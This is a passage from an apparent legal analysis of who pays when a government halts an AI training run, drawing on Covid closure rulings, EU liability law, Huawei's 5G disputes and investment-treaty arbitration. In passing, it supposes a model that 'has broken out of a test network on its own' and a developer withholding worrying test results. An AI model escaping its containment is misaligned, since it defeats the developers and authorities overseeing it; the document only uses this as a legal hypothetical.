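An AI attack that cut off electricity and led to widespread looting would probably count as a serious internal disturbance. An attack by a hostile state that brought two countries close to war might also count. A power cut that people endured calmly would be a weaker case, however much damage it did, because Article 347 requires a threat to law and order. A forecast that control will be lost would hardly qualify, since the disturbance would not have begun.

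## Compensation claims after lawful closures

A developer may seek compensation even if every court upholds the halt order. All the legal systems discussed here offer some route to damages for an unlawful halt, though often on strict conditions. After a lawful one, the developer has to argue that the public should share the cost of a measure that protected the public. Thousands of businesses tried to establish such a duty to pay, known as lawful-act liability, after the Covid-19 closures, but the highest courts of Germany, Spain and Austria rejected their claims.

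### A hotelier and a hairdresser in Germany

German law can entitle someone to compensation for a lawful measure that imposes a "special sacrifice" (*Sonderopfer*) on them. Owners normally have to accept limits on their property that serve the public. But if a lawful measure burdens one owner much more than others, and more than anyone should have to bear alone, the state owes compensation. The idea goes back to the Prussian legal code of 1794.

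The leading ruling on lockdown losses is *III ZR 79/21* (2022), from the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. A man in Brandenburg had to close his hotel and restaurant to the public from 23 March to 7 April 2020, though he could still sell takeaway food. He claimed €27,017.28 for lost earnings, running costs and social-insurance contributions. He had already received €60,000 in emergency aid.

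He relied first on the Infection Protection Act, which pays people whom the authorities bar from working because they may carry a disease. He argued that he should not be worse off than someone who had brought the virus into a business. The court replied that these payments protect individuals from hardship and that parliament had deliberately limited compensation to a few situations. In March 2020 parliament had added a payment for parents who could not work because schools were closed, but none for closed businesses.

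The Act also compensates owners who are not responsible for a danger, but only when the authorities act to prevent an outbreak, not when they fight one that has begun. The court explained that owners have less of a duty to accept losses for the public good while an outbreak is only possible, and that the total losses are usually smaller then. The Act could not cover an AI model, but this reasoning would help a developer because the model order would also come before any harm.

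General police law compensates people whom the authorities target although they did not cause the danger. The court held that the Infection Protection Act displaced this rule, and it doubted that the rule would have applied anyway, since the closure was not aimed at the hotelier. It also rejected his claim for a special sacrifice. Judges had developed that remedy for individual cases, such as decisions about building a road, and in 1987 the same court had refused to extend it to forest owners whose trees were damaged by air pollution. Compensation on such a scale would affect the whole state budget, which is parliament's responsibility.

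A hairdresser in Baden-Württemberg lost the next case, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Entschädigungsanspruch des Betreibers eines Frisörsalons gegen Bundesland wegen coronabedingter Betriebsunterbrechung* (2023). She claimed €8,000 for a six-week closure and argued that the constitution required parliament to compensate her. The court said that everyone has to bear more than usual in a crisis, and that parliament might have a duty to pay only if some people suffered significantly more than others who were also badly affected. It added that the state had limited money and might have to concentrate on protecting the population in a pandemic.

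The court also relied on the €9,000 in aid she had received, which it said had kept her business solvent. But she had to repay it, so the aid helped her survive the closure without reducing her loss. In April 2024 the court rejected further claims and upheld the design of the aid programmes, which it said did not unfairly favour small businesses (Bundesgerichtshof, *Ausgestaltung der Corona Hilfen*, 2024).

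### An unconstitutional lockdown in Spain

Spanish businesses seemed to have a better case, because in July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court found parts of the first lockdown decree unconstitutional. The government had used a state of alarm, which allows it to restrict rights but not suspend them. When a court strikes down a statute, Spanish law normally presumes that the statute caused unlawful harm if the claimant had challenged it on that ground. But the Constitutional Court said its ruling would not by itself support claims for compensation. The court may have had the cost in mind, since MiraCorredor's *Los hosteleros reclaman lo que han dejado de ingresar por los cierres* reports that about a thousand hospitality businesses were preparing claims of up to €67 billion.

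On 31 October 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed a hospitality company's claim, the first it decided of more than 7,000 pending cases. It held that the company had a legal duty to bear its loss. The Constitutional Court had criticised the legal form of the lockdown but found the measures suitable, necessary and proportionate. The Supreme Court also concluded from public-health law and the precautionary principle that claimants had to prove the measures unjustified.

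Lozano Cutanda (2023), a professor of administrative law, disputes in *El Tribunal Supremo restringe la responsabilidad del Estado legislador por los daños* that the burden was general. Restaurants and hotels had to close, while food shops stayed open and makers of medical supplies gained business. She would have treated the decrees as a form of expropriation, which requires compensation. She also objects that the precautionary principle allows a government to act before it has proof but does not excuse it from paying for the damage. This second objection is convincing, because precaution in *Pfizer* determined whether a ban was valid, and a state can have good reason to act on a suspicion and still owe compensation to a company harmed by that action if the suspicion proves wrong.

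A single developer may still have a claim after this ruling. Article 120 of Spain's expropriation act grants compensation when civil authorities damage or requisition property because of an epidemic, a flood or a serious threat to public safety. The Supreme Court said that the article covers specific measures, not general legislation, and the model order would be a specific measure. But the claimant must show that the state destroyed, requisitioned or actually impaired its goods or rights. The government would reply that the developer still had its chips and its model, and had lost only time.

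### Austria's rescue package

Section 32 of Austria's Epidemics Act 1950 required the state to compensate businesses for lost earnings when it closed them to stop a disease. In March 2020 parliament passed a new law under which the health minister banned customers from most shops. The new law also disapplied the 1950 Act's closure rules, which removed the right to compensation.

Several retailers challenged the disapplication of the old Act, arguing that the authorities could have closed the shops under it and had disapplied it only to avoid paying compensation. In *G 202/2020-20, V 408/2020-20* (2020), the Austrian Constitutional Court accepted that the ban severely restricted property, although it was too short to amount to expropriation. But the court held that the constitution did not require compensation. According to the headnote on the legal database JUSLINE, the main reason was that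 parliament had made the ban part of a large rescue package that cushioned its economic effects. The businesses also had no vested right to the payments under the old Act.

The retailers did win on another point. In mid-April the minister had let ordinary shops reopen only if they had no more than 400 square metres of customer space, and the court found this limit unlawful.

In a crisis that affects everyone, aid can be fairer than compensation because a government can direct it to the businesses that would otherwise fail. Aid also affects how people judge a closure. *Responsabilidad patrimonial y COVID*, a Spanish journal article, criticises Spain's Constitutional Court for comparing the Spanish closures with those in Belgium, France and Germany without mentioning that those countries had paid direct aid to the affected sectors.

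A government that halts one training run is unlikely to set up a rescue package for the developer, so it could not defend itself as Austria did. According to Verwaltungsgericht Wien, Vienna's administrative court, the Austrian constitution may require compensation when the state imposes an unjustified special sacrifice on one person or a group. The government would argue that singling out this developer was justified because the developer's model was the dangerous one.

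### France and liability without fault

France is the most generous of these countries in principle. Its courts hold that citizens should share public burdens equally, so the state may have to compensate someone who bears an unusual share, even if no official did anything wrong.

In *La Fleurette* (1938), the Conseil d'État applied this principle to an Act of Parliament. A 1934 law had banned cream substitutes not made purely from milk, to protect dairy farmers, and a company had to stop making one called Gradine. The court ordered the state to compensate the company because nothing suggested that parliament had meant it to bear the cost alone. In *Commune de Gavarnie* (1963), the court extended the principle to a mayor's lawful order. The mayor had made walkers and mule riders use separate paths in a Pyrenean village, and a souvenir seller lost much of his trade as a result.

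The claimant's loss has to be special, meaning it affects only a few people, and abnormal, meaning it is more serious than the ordinary inconveniences of life or business. A developer stopped by an individual order would easily show that its loss was special. A loss of €270 million would probably be abnormal for a start-up, but might not be for a company that earns that much in a day. Even when a loss meets both conditions, Parliament can exclude compensation.

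However, the judges in *La Fleurette* noted that nobody had called Gradine a danger to public health. In *Ax'ion* (2005), a case about the forced closure of a grain silo, the Conseil d'État set a stricter condition for businesses that do create a danger. The operator can claim only if its loss is serious and special and exceeds the risks that such a business necessarily involves. A government would argue that anyone training the most capable AI models knows a safety authority may stop them. The developer could answer that the normal risks of its business include a short pause for repairs but not a 90-day suspension based on a mistaken forecast.

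### Burmah Oil and the Act that reversed it

In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations near Rangoon so that the Japanese army could not use them. The owners sued for tens of millions of pounds, and the House of Lords ruled for them by three votes to two in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964). The government had acted under the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining non-statutory powers. The majority held that the Crown could lawfully destroy property to defend the country but had to pay for it, unless the damage occurred in actual fighting.

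Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished this right to compensation, including for claims that had already started. The owners, who had won the most important British case on compensation for lawful destruction a year earlier, therefore lost the money. Parliament could do the same to a British developer with a good claim against the state, although today the developer could also bring a claim under the Convention right to property.

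The case might not have helped a developer anyway, because the model order would not destroy or take its property. In *France, Fenwick v The King* (1927), the authorities had stopped a company from unloading a ship's coal during a miners' dispute, and the court held that a mere prohibition gave no right to compensation at common law. If a minister halted a model under a statute, the developer's claim would depend on the statute's wording. For example, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets emergency regulations provide for the confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation".

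### What the EU pays for

EU law compensates for unlawful acts only if the breach is sufficiently serious. The Court of Justice set out the modern test in *Bergaderm* (2000). In 1995 the Commission limited the use of a substance in suntan products because it might cause cancer. Bergaderm, a French company that made a sun oil containing the substance, went into liquidation. It argued that the measure was directed at its product alone and that the Commission had misjudged the science.

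The Court held that the test depends on how much discretion the institution had, and that whether the measure was general or individual is not decisive. A simple breach of the law may be enough if the institution had little or no discretion. If it had a lot, the claimant must show that it manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion. Bergaderm lost because the Commission had made no such error. The Commission would have considerable discretion in judging the risk from an AI model, so a developer would have to show much more than a mistaken assessment. National authorities that break EU law face essentially the same test.

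*Artegodan* shows that a company can have an order annulled and still be denied damages. A pharmaceutical company had the order withdrawing its appetite suppressant annulled, then claimed about €1.4 million. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2012. The Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawal, but the rules dividing power between the EU and its member states are not, on their own, meant to protect companies. The Commission had also misapplied the conditions for withdrawing a medicine, which are meant to protect companies. However, that breach was not serious enough to justify damages, because the legal and scientific questions were complex and public health had priority.

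This is a problem for a developer because its best argument against a Commission order is that Article 93 of the AI Act does not cover training. It could get the order annulled on that ground and still receive no compensation. It would improve its chances of compensation by also arguing from the start that the order had no basis in law and therefore breached its freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter grants to companies directly.

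A company that was denied a hearing may have a better claim, since the Commission has no discretion to ignore the right to be heard. In *Commission v Schneider Electric* (2009), the Court accepted that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach by blocking a merger without properly warning the company of one of its objections. But Schneider, which had claimed about €1.7 billion, recovered only some of its procedural costs, because it could not show that the Commission would have approved the merger if it had given the warning.

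EU law offers almost no compensation if the order was lawful. FIAMM, an Italian battery maker with no part in the banana trade, had to pay 100% customs duties in the United States when the US retaliated against EU banana import rules that broke world trade law. The Court of First Instance accepted in 2005 that the EU could in principle be liable without any unlawful conduct, but considered this loss a normal risk of exporting. In *FIAMM* (2008), however, the Court of Justice held that no such liability exists for the EU's legislative acts, because the member states' legal systems have no common rule on it.

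The Court did not expressly rule on individual orders, so a developer has some room to argue. It also said that a legislative measure could be unlawful if it destroyed the substance of the right to property or the freedom to do business and offered no compensation. Neither point would help much against the model order. The Court refused to compensate FIAMM, which had no part in the trade dispute that harmed it, so it is very unlikely to create a new remedy for a company whose own model caused the alarm.

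### One developer and the danger it created

The lockdown claims failed largely because so many people had suffered. A court that compensated one hairdresser would have had to compensate them all, at the expense of taxpayers who had also lived through the lockdown. These reasons do not apply to a halt aimed at one or two developers. Everyone would benefit from the added safety while those developers bore the cost, and the state could afford to compensate them. The Bundesgerichtshof noted in the hotelier's case that earlier awards had concerned individual measures, including administrative orders, and the model order would be such a measure.

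However, under an old rule, whoever creates a danger has to remove it at their own expense. A factory owner cannot make the state pay for repairing a leaking tank, even if no other factory has a leak. German police law explicitly provides compensation for people who are not responsible for a danger, but not for those who caused it or own the dangerous thing.

How the rule applies depends on what the authority fears. If a model has broken out of a test network on its own, the developer is clearly responsible. If the danger is that hackers might misuse the model, the developer can argue that the hackers would cause the harm, just as a knife maker is not responsible for a stabbing. The authority would reply that the developer owns the model and is responsible for its condition. That reply is strong if the model would give ordinary criminals the means to shut down a hospital, but weak if other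 models already do.

The two arguments also conflict. The more unusual the danger from the model, the easier it is to explain why the authority singled out the developer, but the clearer it is that the developer is responsible. If the model was no more dangerous than its competitors', the developer's burden was special but the order was probably unlawful, so the developer should claim damages on that basis instead. Lawful-act liability is therefore most useful between these cases, when the authority had good reason to suspect the model but later found it harmless.

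German courts have held that someone who only appeared to be the source of a danger must obey the order, but can afterwards claim compensation like a person who was not responsible, unless they caused the false impression themselves. A developer might lose its claim on this ground if it had refused to let officials test its model or had advertised the model's frightening abilities.

Germany's nuclear industry is the closest comparison, because the state halted a dangerous technology that only a few companies owned. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The energy company RWE challenged the order for its plant at Biblis, and a court found it unlawful in 2013, partly because the authority had not given the company a hearing. RWE then claimed €235 million, close to the loss in the model order,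 but does not appear to have obtained a judgment on that claim. Its competitor E.ON claimed about €380 million, but a court in Hanover dismissed the claim in 2016 because E.ON had obeyed the orders when it could have prevented the loss by challenging them.

In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the permanent phase-out that followed the three-month halt. It held that parliament could end nuclear power because of its risks without compensating the companies for all their losses. But parliament did have to compensate them for some of the electricity output that earlier legislation had guaranteed, and for investments they had made because a 2010 law had extended the reactors' lives. In 2021 the state agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. This was largely because the state had broken its promises, so an AI developer would have a much better claim if an authority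 had approved its training run before halting it.

### Who would pay the €270 million?

The table applies these rules to the model order, again splitting the loss into €90 million of continuing costs and €180 million of expected profit.

| Who issued the order | Lawful, and the model was dangerous | Lawful, but the model proved harmless | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| German authority | Nothing | Perhaps €90 million | About €90 million, or up to €270 million if an official was at fault |
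| French government | Probably nothing | Perhaps €60 million | Up to €270 million, as far as the developer can prove it |
| European Commission | Nothing | Nothing | Often nothing, but up to €210 million in the example below |

In Germany, police-law compensation usually covers direct losses and ordinary earnings. A new model has no ordinary earnings yet, so the developer would probably recover only its continuing costs, and only if the statute behind the order left room for this claim. If that statute had its own limited compensation rules, as the infection-control statute does, a court might treat them as complete and reject any further claim.

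If the order was unlawful, the developer could also claim for official liability, which covers lost profit but requires fault. The hotelier could not make this claim, partly because officials who make general rules owe their duties to the public, whereas an official who signs an order against one company owes duties to that company. But German courts usually find no fault if a panel of judges has already considered the measure lawful. A developer that loses before one court and wins on appeal may therefore get the order annulled but not recover the €180 million in lost profit. It would also lose the claim if, like E.ON, it had not challenged the order in time.

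The French figure depends on how much of the halt a judge regards as a normal business risk. If the judge thinks any developer of such models must expect to lose 30 days to safety checks, the other 60 days would be abnormal, and the developer's continuing costs over those days come to €60 million. The developer could add its lost profit only if it showed that the profit was reasonably certain, for example because customers had already signed contracts for the finished model.

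Suppose the developer sues the Commission for ignoring its right to be heard, and a hearing would have led officials to accept a new safeguard after 20 days. The breach would then have caused the remaining 70 days of the halt, which cost €210 million. The developer would have to prove that the safeguard would have worked and that the Commission would have accepted it. Schneider could not prove the equivalent for its merger. The developer would be wise to offer the safeguard in writing on the first day, so that the Commission could not later claim that nobody had suggested it.

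### Writing compensation into a halt statute

Because the existing rules are so uncertain, a parliament that creates a power to halt AI should decide in advance who pays. The fairness argument, as in *La Fleurette*, is that one company should not be left to pay for a precaution that benefits the public. This is convincing when the company followed every rule and the danger turned out not to exist.

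Compensation could also make developers more willing to disclose risks. An authority needs information that only the developer has, and a developer that expects to lose €270 million has a reason to withhold a worrying test result. Many governments pay farmers for livestock slaughtered to stop a disease, partly so that farmers report sick animals promptly, and Germany refuses payment to those who do not. A developer that expected to recover its costs might also cooperate sooner instead of spending the first weeks in court.

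The main objection is that compensation gives developers less reason to avoid starting dangerous runs and makes investors more willing to bear the risk. A company could also exaggerate the profit it had expected from a model that nobody has used. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay some of the world's richest companies when the hairdresser in Baden-Württemberg got no compensation.

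Officials might also hesitate to order a halt if each order could cost their agency hundreds of millions of euros. This would be irrational from society's point of view, because compensation only moves the loss from the company to the public, but an agency with a budget of €50 million would still worry about its own costs. A statute could avoid this problem by requiring compensation to come from the general budget or from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The fund would insure developers against mistaken halts without using taxpayers' money.

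A lack of compensation can also distort decisions. In Germany, a state that halts one harmless run may owe €90 million. If it halts ten, each developer's burden looks less special, and the state might owe nothing even though the total loss would be €2.7 billion. An authority worried about its budget would have a reason to stop more companies than necessary.

A sensible compromise would be to pay a developer's continuing costs, but not its expected profit, if tests during the halt showed that the run had not been dangerous. Developers that had broken safety rules or withheld information would not qualify. For the model order, the payment would be at most €90 million, and nothing if the authority's suspicion proved correct. Someone independent of the authority would have to judge the tests, because the authority would be tempted to find the run dangerous to avoid paying.

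Even a good compensation clause might not last. Austria's Epidemics Act had provided for compensation for seventy years, but parliament disapplied that provision for closed shops within days of first facing a large payout. A parliament can more easily keep such a commitment to one developer than to every shop in the country. But a developer that had just frightened the public would have little support in parliament, and its compensation would be most secure if the state had to pay it in instalments while the halt was still in force.

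## Huawei's exclusion from 5G networks and investment arbitration

A foreign developer that recovers nothing in the national courts may still have a claim under an investment treaty, in which states promise to treat each other's investors fairly. If a state breaks the treaty, an investor can usually claim damages before an arbitral tribunal. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei is pursuing such a claim against Sweden, which kept Huawei's equipment out of new 5G networks for security reasons. Huawei first challenged the ban in the Swedish courts, and an Estonian operator has taken a dispute over a similar ban to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. As in a halt order, the governments acted against one company's technology because of harm it might do in future.

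### A suspension in Stockholm

On 20 October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, approved four bidders for an auction of 5G radio frequencies. PTS barred them from using products from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in the new networks, according to a legal filing on the arbitration database italaw. The Star's *Huawei 5G ban is upheld by Swedish court in further blow* (2021) reports that PTS acted on the recommendation of the intelligence services. The deadline for removing equipment already in place was 1 January 2025, according to Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban*.

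Huawei appealed to the Administrative Court in Stockholm. On 9 November, the day before the auction was due to start, the court suspended the conditions that concerned Huawei, without finding the ban unlawful, and PTS postponed the auction. A Swedish court normally suspends a decision only if the appeal will probably succeed, but it can do so on a weaker case if the decision would cause harm that is hard to reverse. Huawei had a strong argument for such harm because operators rarely change suppliers once they have built a network.

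The Administrative Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 16 December, and PTS held the auction on 19 January 2021, ten weeks late. In June 2021 the Administrative Court upheld the ban itself. It reasoned that only the security service and the armed forces had a full picture of the threats to Sweden, and gave their assessment great weight. TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports that the appeal court agreed a year later.

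A developer could gain more from a short suspension than Huawei did. Huawei only delayed the auction, and the ban was just as severe when it was restored. If a court suspended the model order on day 20 and a higher court restored it 37 days later, as happened to the Swedish ban, the developer could train for those 37 days and avoid €111 million of its loss, provided that the order's 90 days kept running during the suspension.

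PTS addressed its decision to the operators, but the Swedish courts still examined Huawei's arguments. They might therefore also hear a company that rents computers to a halted developer, especially if the order named that company, as PTS's decision named Huawei.

### National security and the reach of EU law

In 2022 Elisa Eesti, an Estonian mobile operator, asked for permission to use Huawei hardware and software. The authorities classed Huawei as high-risk and gave Elisa only temporary permits. According to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026), the permits ran until the end of 2025 for 5G equipment and the end of 2029 for older networks. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that the dispute concerns the base stations that connect phones to the network rather than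 the core that controls it. Elisa sued on 1 December 2022, according to Cobalt's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*, and in May 2024 a court in Tallinn referred six questions to the Court of Justice.

One question was whether EU law applies at all, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose role is to propose a ruling to the judges, concluded in her opinion of 19 March 2026 that it does. States choose how to protect their security, but their measures must still comply with EU law, as the Court had held in *Protectus* (2024), a Slovak case about a company's security clearance. Elisa's case was also closely connected to EU law because the EU's telecoms code requires member states to keep networks secure.

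Ćapeta accepted that a state may exclude a manufacturer's equipment, but not on the basis of a general suspicion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), the authority must assess how the operator intends to use the equipment and what risks that use creates, and it may draw on risk assessments by EU bodies. She thought that the EU courts could not make the technical and political assessment themselves, but that a national authority must give judges a reasonable explanation of why the risk is genuine.

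Another Advocate General's opinion, in a case about Lithuanian companies excluded from public contracts, is more demanding. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, the threat must be real, present and sufficiently serious, and the authority must use up-to-date information, set the length of each exclusion individually and review it periodically. If the Court adopts these conditions and extends them to AI, an authority could not halt every suspicious training run for a standard 90 days. A government that relied on a forecast would also have difficulty showing that the threat was present.

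That opinion would let a security body issue binding assessments, provided the body respects EU law and judges can examine the classified material. Hungary shows how such a system can go wrong. Matevžič (2026) writes in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that the security agencies' opinions bind the Hungarian immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner learns the reasons. She works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has litigated against this system for years. The Court of Justice held in *ZZ* (2013) that a person excluded on security grounds must at least learn the essence of those grounds, much as the House of Lords had held for terrorism suspects under control orders. But *ZZ* concerned an individual's right to enter a country, so a developer ordered to halt its work could not be sure of the same treatment.

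A developer might find it harder than Elisa did to show that EU law applies to a national halt, because the AI Act does not require member states to stop dangerous training runs. The developer could argue instead that the halt restricts its freedom to provide services across the EU. This argument is strong if the authority switches off a chatbot with customers in several member states, but weaker if it suspends the training of an unreleased model. Even then, the developer could still point to a cross-border link if a company from one member state owned the data centre in another.

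The Court of Justice had not given judgment by September 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. Jones Day, in *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures*, expected a ruling before the end of the year. Elisa's 5G permit had expired eleven weeks before the Advocate General gave her opinion. Moise (2026), in *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*, reports that on 1 July 2026, more than two years after Huawei sued Romania, a Bucharest court paused the case until the Court of Justice decides Elisa's.

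### Time to adapt

Like the Strasbourg court, Ćapeta distinguished between taking property and controlling its use when she considered the right to property in Article 17 of the Charter. Elisa could keep the equipment running until the permits expired, so she thought Estonia had only limited its use and would normally owe no compensation. But she told the Tallinn court to check whether Elisa had enough time to adapt, counting from the day the government first proposed the law, and whether the burden was disproportionate. If either check reveals a problem, the court may have to consider reasonable compensation. A Danish court went further in June 2026 and ordered the state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million for the removal of its Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

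A developer could strengthen its case by pointing out that Elisa had at least three years to replace its 5G equipment, whereas an urgent halt gives no notice. The authority would answer that Elisa had to give up its equipment permanently, while a developer can switch its computers back on after 90 days. However, much of the €90 million in continuing costs would be rent for chips, and a few weeks' notice might have let the developer lease them to someone else. A court could reasonably award compensation for that part of the loss and refuse the rest.

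### Huawei's claim against Sweden

Huawei asked for arbitration on 7 January 2022, while its Swedish appeal was still pending. It relied on a 1982 investment treaty between China and Sweden, according to the International Arbitration Database's *Huawei v Sweden*. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, administers the case. Huawei demanded at least 5.2 billion kronor, about €500 million, for 2021 to 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Huawei stämmer Sverige på miljardbelopp*. The 5G licences run for 25 years, so the final claim could be much larger.

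According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), Huawei argues that Sweden prevented the company's Swedish subsidiary from performing contracts with mobile operators and so destroyed that part of the business. Its claims also cover the removal of its 3G and 4G equipment from certain frequencies and its exclusion from future 6G and 7G networks.

Sweden argues that Huawei has no investment that the treaty protects. Huawei owns its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company, and Sweden reads the treaty as covering only what Chinese investors own directly. The treaty defines Swedish investors to include companies with "a predominating Swedish interest" but has no such phrase for Chinese investors. Huawei replies that the treaty covers "every kind of asset", including shares and contractual rights, and that states that want to exclude indirect ownership must do so expressly.

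Sweden also argues that Huawei never had a right to supply the 5G networks, because operators needed a state licence to build them, and that the Chinese government had not authorised a 5G investment. An AI developer should expect a similar argument, though no European country requires a licence to train a model. The developer could therefore reply that its work was already legal, whereas Huawei was hoping to enter a market the state had not yet opened.

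In March 2023 the tribunal refused Sweden's request to decide these objections first. It held a hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. Each side could then file up to 135,000 words of further argument, and submissions on costs were due by June 2025, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). The tribunal does not appear to have issued an award by early December 2026, almost five years after Huawei's request.

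### What a treaty claim can win

A claimant has to be an investor from one treaty country with an investment in the other. Chips in a local data centre or shares in a local subsidiary would normally qualify. A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet may have no investment in the customer's country. Unlike an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights, an investor usually does not have to go through the national courts first, although some treaties require investors to pursue their case there for a certain period.

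Treaties normally require compensation for expropriation. This includes indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps legal title but the state destroys most of the investment's value or the owner's control over it. A temporary halt seldom goes that far. In *S.D. Myers v Canada* (2000), an American waste company challenged Canada's ban of more than a year on exports of PCB, a toxic industrial chemical. The tribunal considered the ban a delay rather than an expropriation. In *Wena Hotels v Egypt* (2000), a British company lost possession of two hotels for almost a year, and the tribunal did find an expropriation. A developer under the model order would keep its computers and wait only 90 days, so its case would be closer to *S.D. Myers*.

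S.D. Myers still won about 6 million Canadian dollars, because Canada had closed the border mainly to protect its own waste companies. The tribunal found discrimination and a breach of the duty to give investors fair and equitable treatment. Fair and equitable treatment is a vague standard, but tribunals have used it against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and broken assurances, and it would probably be the developer's main argument. A government that gave no specific reasons, refused to hear the company and let a domestic competitor continue an equally risky run would be at serious risk of losing.

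The developer would find it much harder to prove its lost profit. In December 2025 a tribunal in Stockholm dismissed a Dutch company's claim for at least €22.7 million over Ukraine's reform of renewable-energy payments. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Арбітраж у Стокгольмі прийняв рішення щодо "зеленого тарифу" в Україні*, relying on the Ukrainian justice ministry, reports that the tribunal refused to base compensation on hypothetical future income. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Мін'юст*, the ministry also says the tribunal found that the investor had no protected expectation that the rules would stay the same. Ukraine had changed the rules for a whole industry, so the award is less relevant to a halt aimed at one developer. But an unfinished AI model has no sales record, so here too the developer might recover only its €90 million in continuing costs.

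Tribunals award money and very rarely reverse a public decision. They can order provisional measures, but many treaties make investors wait three or six months before filing a claim, so the model order would often expire before they could file. In Huawei's case, the tribunal issued its first procedural order about half a year after the request.

Arbitral awards can nevertheless be far larger than those of human-rights courts. In July 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos €1.9 billion, the largest award in the court's history. The same month, arbitral tribunals awarded the company's majority shareholders about $50 billion.

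### Police powers, security clauses and necessity

A state can defend itself by arguing that it was protecting the public with its ordinary regulatory powers, which lawyers call police powers. In *Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company sought about $22 million because Uruguay had made it cover 80% of each cigarette packet with health warnings and sell only one version of each brand. The tribunal held that a state does not expropriate property when it takes a genuine, proportionate and non-discriminatory measure to protect public health. It also held that Uruguay could rely on international evidence about smoking instead of doing its own studies. Philip Morris lost and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

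One arbitrator dissented on the rule allowing only one version of each brand, which hardly any other country had adopted. That dissent would interest an AI developer, because governments have much less experience of halting training runs than of regulating tobacco. Uruguay's rules also applied to the whole industry, so Philip Morris could not complain of being singled out. But the tribunal's decision would help a government that halted a model after its own safety institute and several foreign ones had found the same danger.

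Some treaties also contain a clause about essential security interests, and its wording matters a great deal. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite capacity, saying it needed the frequencies for the armed forces and other public purposes. Investors from Mauritius and Germany brought separate claims.

India's treaty with Mauritius exempted action "directed to" the protection of essential security. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal decided that this exemption covered the 60% of the frequencies that India had reserved for defence, and that India had expropriated the rest. The German treaty protected measures only "to the extent necessary" for security. A different tribunal held in 2017 that India had not met that condition, so Deutsche Telekom could claim for its whole investment. India eventually owed the Mauritian investors about $111 million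 and Deutsche Telekom about $93 million, plus interest.

A tribunal could divide the order on the model in a similar way. Suppose officials needed 54 days to test the model for dangerous abilities, then kept the order in force for another 36 so that a domestic company could catch up. Under a clause like the one in the Mauritian treaty, the state would probably owe nothing for the first 54 days. The developer would lose €108 million over the other 36 days, including €36 million in continuing costs.

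Necessity is the least predictable defence. During its economic collapse in 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze gas prices and ended their link to the dollar, which badly hurt American investors in its gas companies. The investment treaty between the two countries allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security. In *CMS v Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected this defence and awarded $133 million. In *LG&E v Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted it for almost seventeen months of the same crisis and reduced the damages accordingly. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals, and both decisions were unanimous. Review committees later annulled two other awards against Argentina because the tribunals had made mistakes about necessity.

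The defence is even stricter under general international law, which requires that the state face a grave and imminent danger, have no other way to avert it and not have contributed substantially to the situation. A government that could have let the developer continue under supervision would fail the second condition. The American treaties with European states contain clauses much like Argentina's, but tribunals do not have to follow earlier awards, so a government's lawyers could not confidently predict how one would apply to an AI halt.

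### Which developers have a treaty

Nine EU states have investment treaties with the United States: Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. All nine concluded these treaties in the 1990s, before joining the EU. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Sweden and the UK have none. An American developer could therefore bring a treaty claim over a halted data centre in Warsaw but not over one in Frankfurt.

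The American government could sometimes bring a claim for an American company under an older type of treaty. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an American-owned electronics factory for six months. The US later sued Italy before the International Court of Justice and lost in 1989, mainly because the factory's owners had already been in financial difficulty. The judges added that a requisition can be unlawful under national law without being arbitrary under the treaty. A developer would also need its own government to bring such a case, and might wait decades for the result.

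Alternatively, the developer could own its European business through a subsidiary in a third country. Germany and France have investment treaties with many countries outside the EU, and some of these treaties protect any company registered in the partner country. The developer would have to arrange this early. After Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. A developer that moved its shares after a regulator's warning would probably lose for the same reason. Some treaties also let a state refuse protection to a company that has no real business in the country where it is registered.

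The French developer Mistral could not use investment arbitration against Germany, and an American developer would gain nothing by bringing an arbitration claim against Germany through its Irish subsidiary. In *Achmea* (2018), a Dutch insurer had won €22 million from Slovakia under an investment treaty between the two countries. The Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the Court. In *Komstroy* (2021), the Court extended this reasoning to disputes between EU investors and EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. Most member states have since ended the investment treaties between them.

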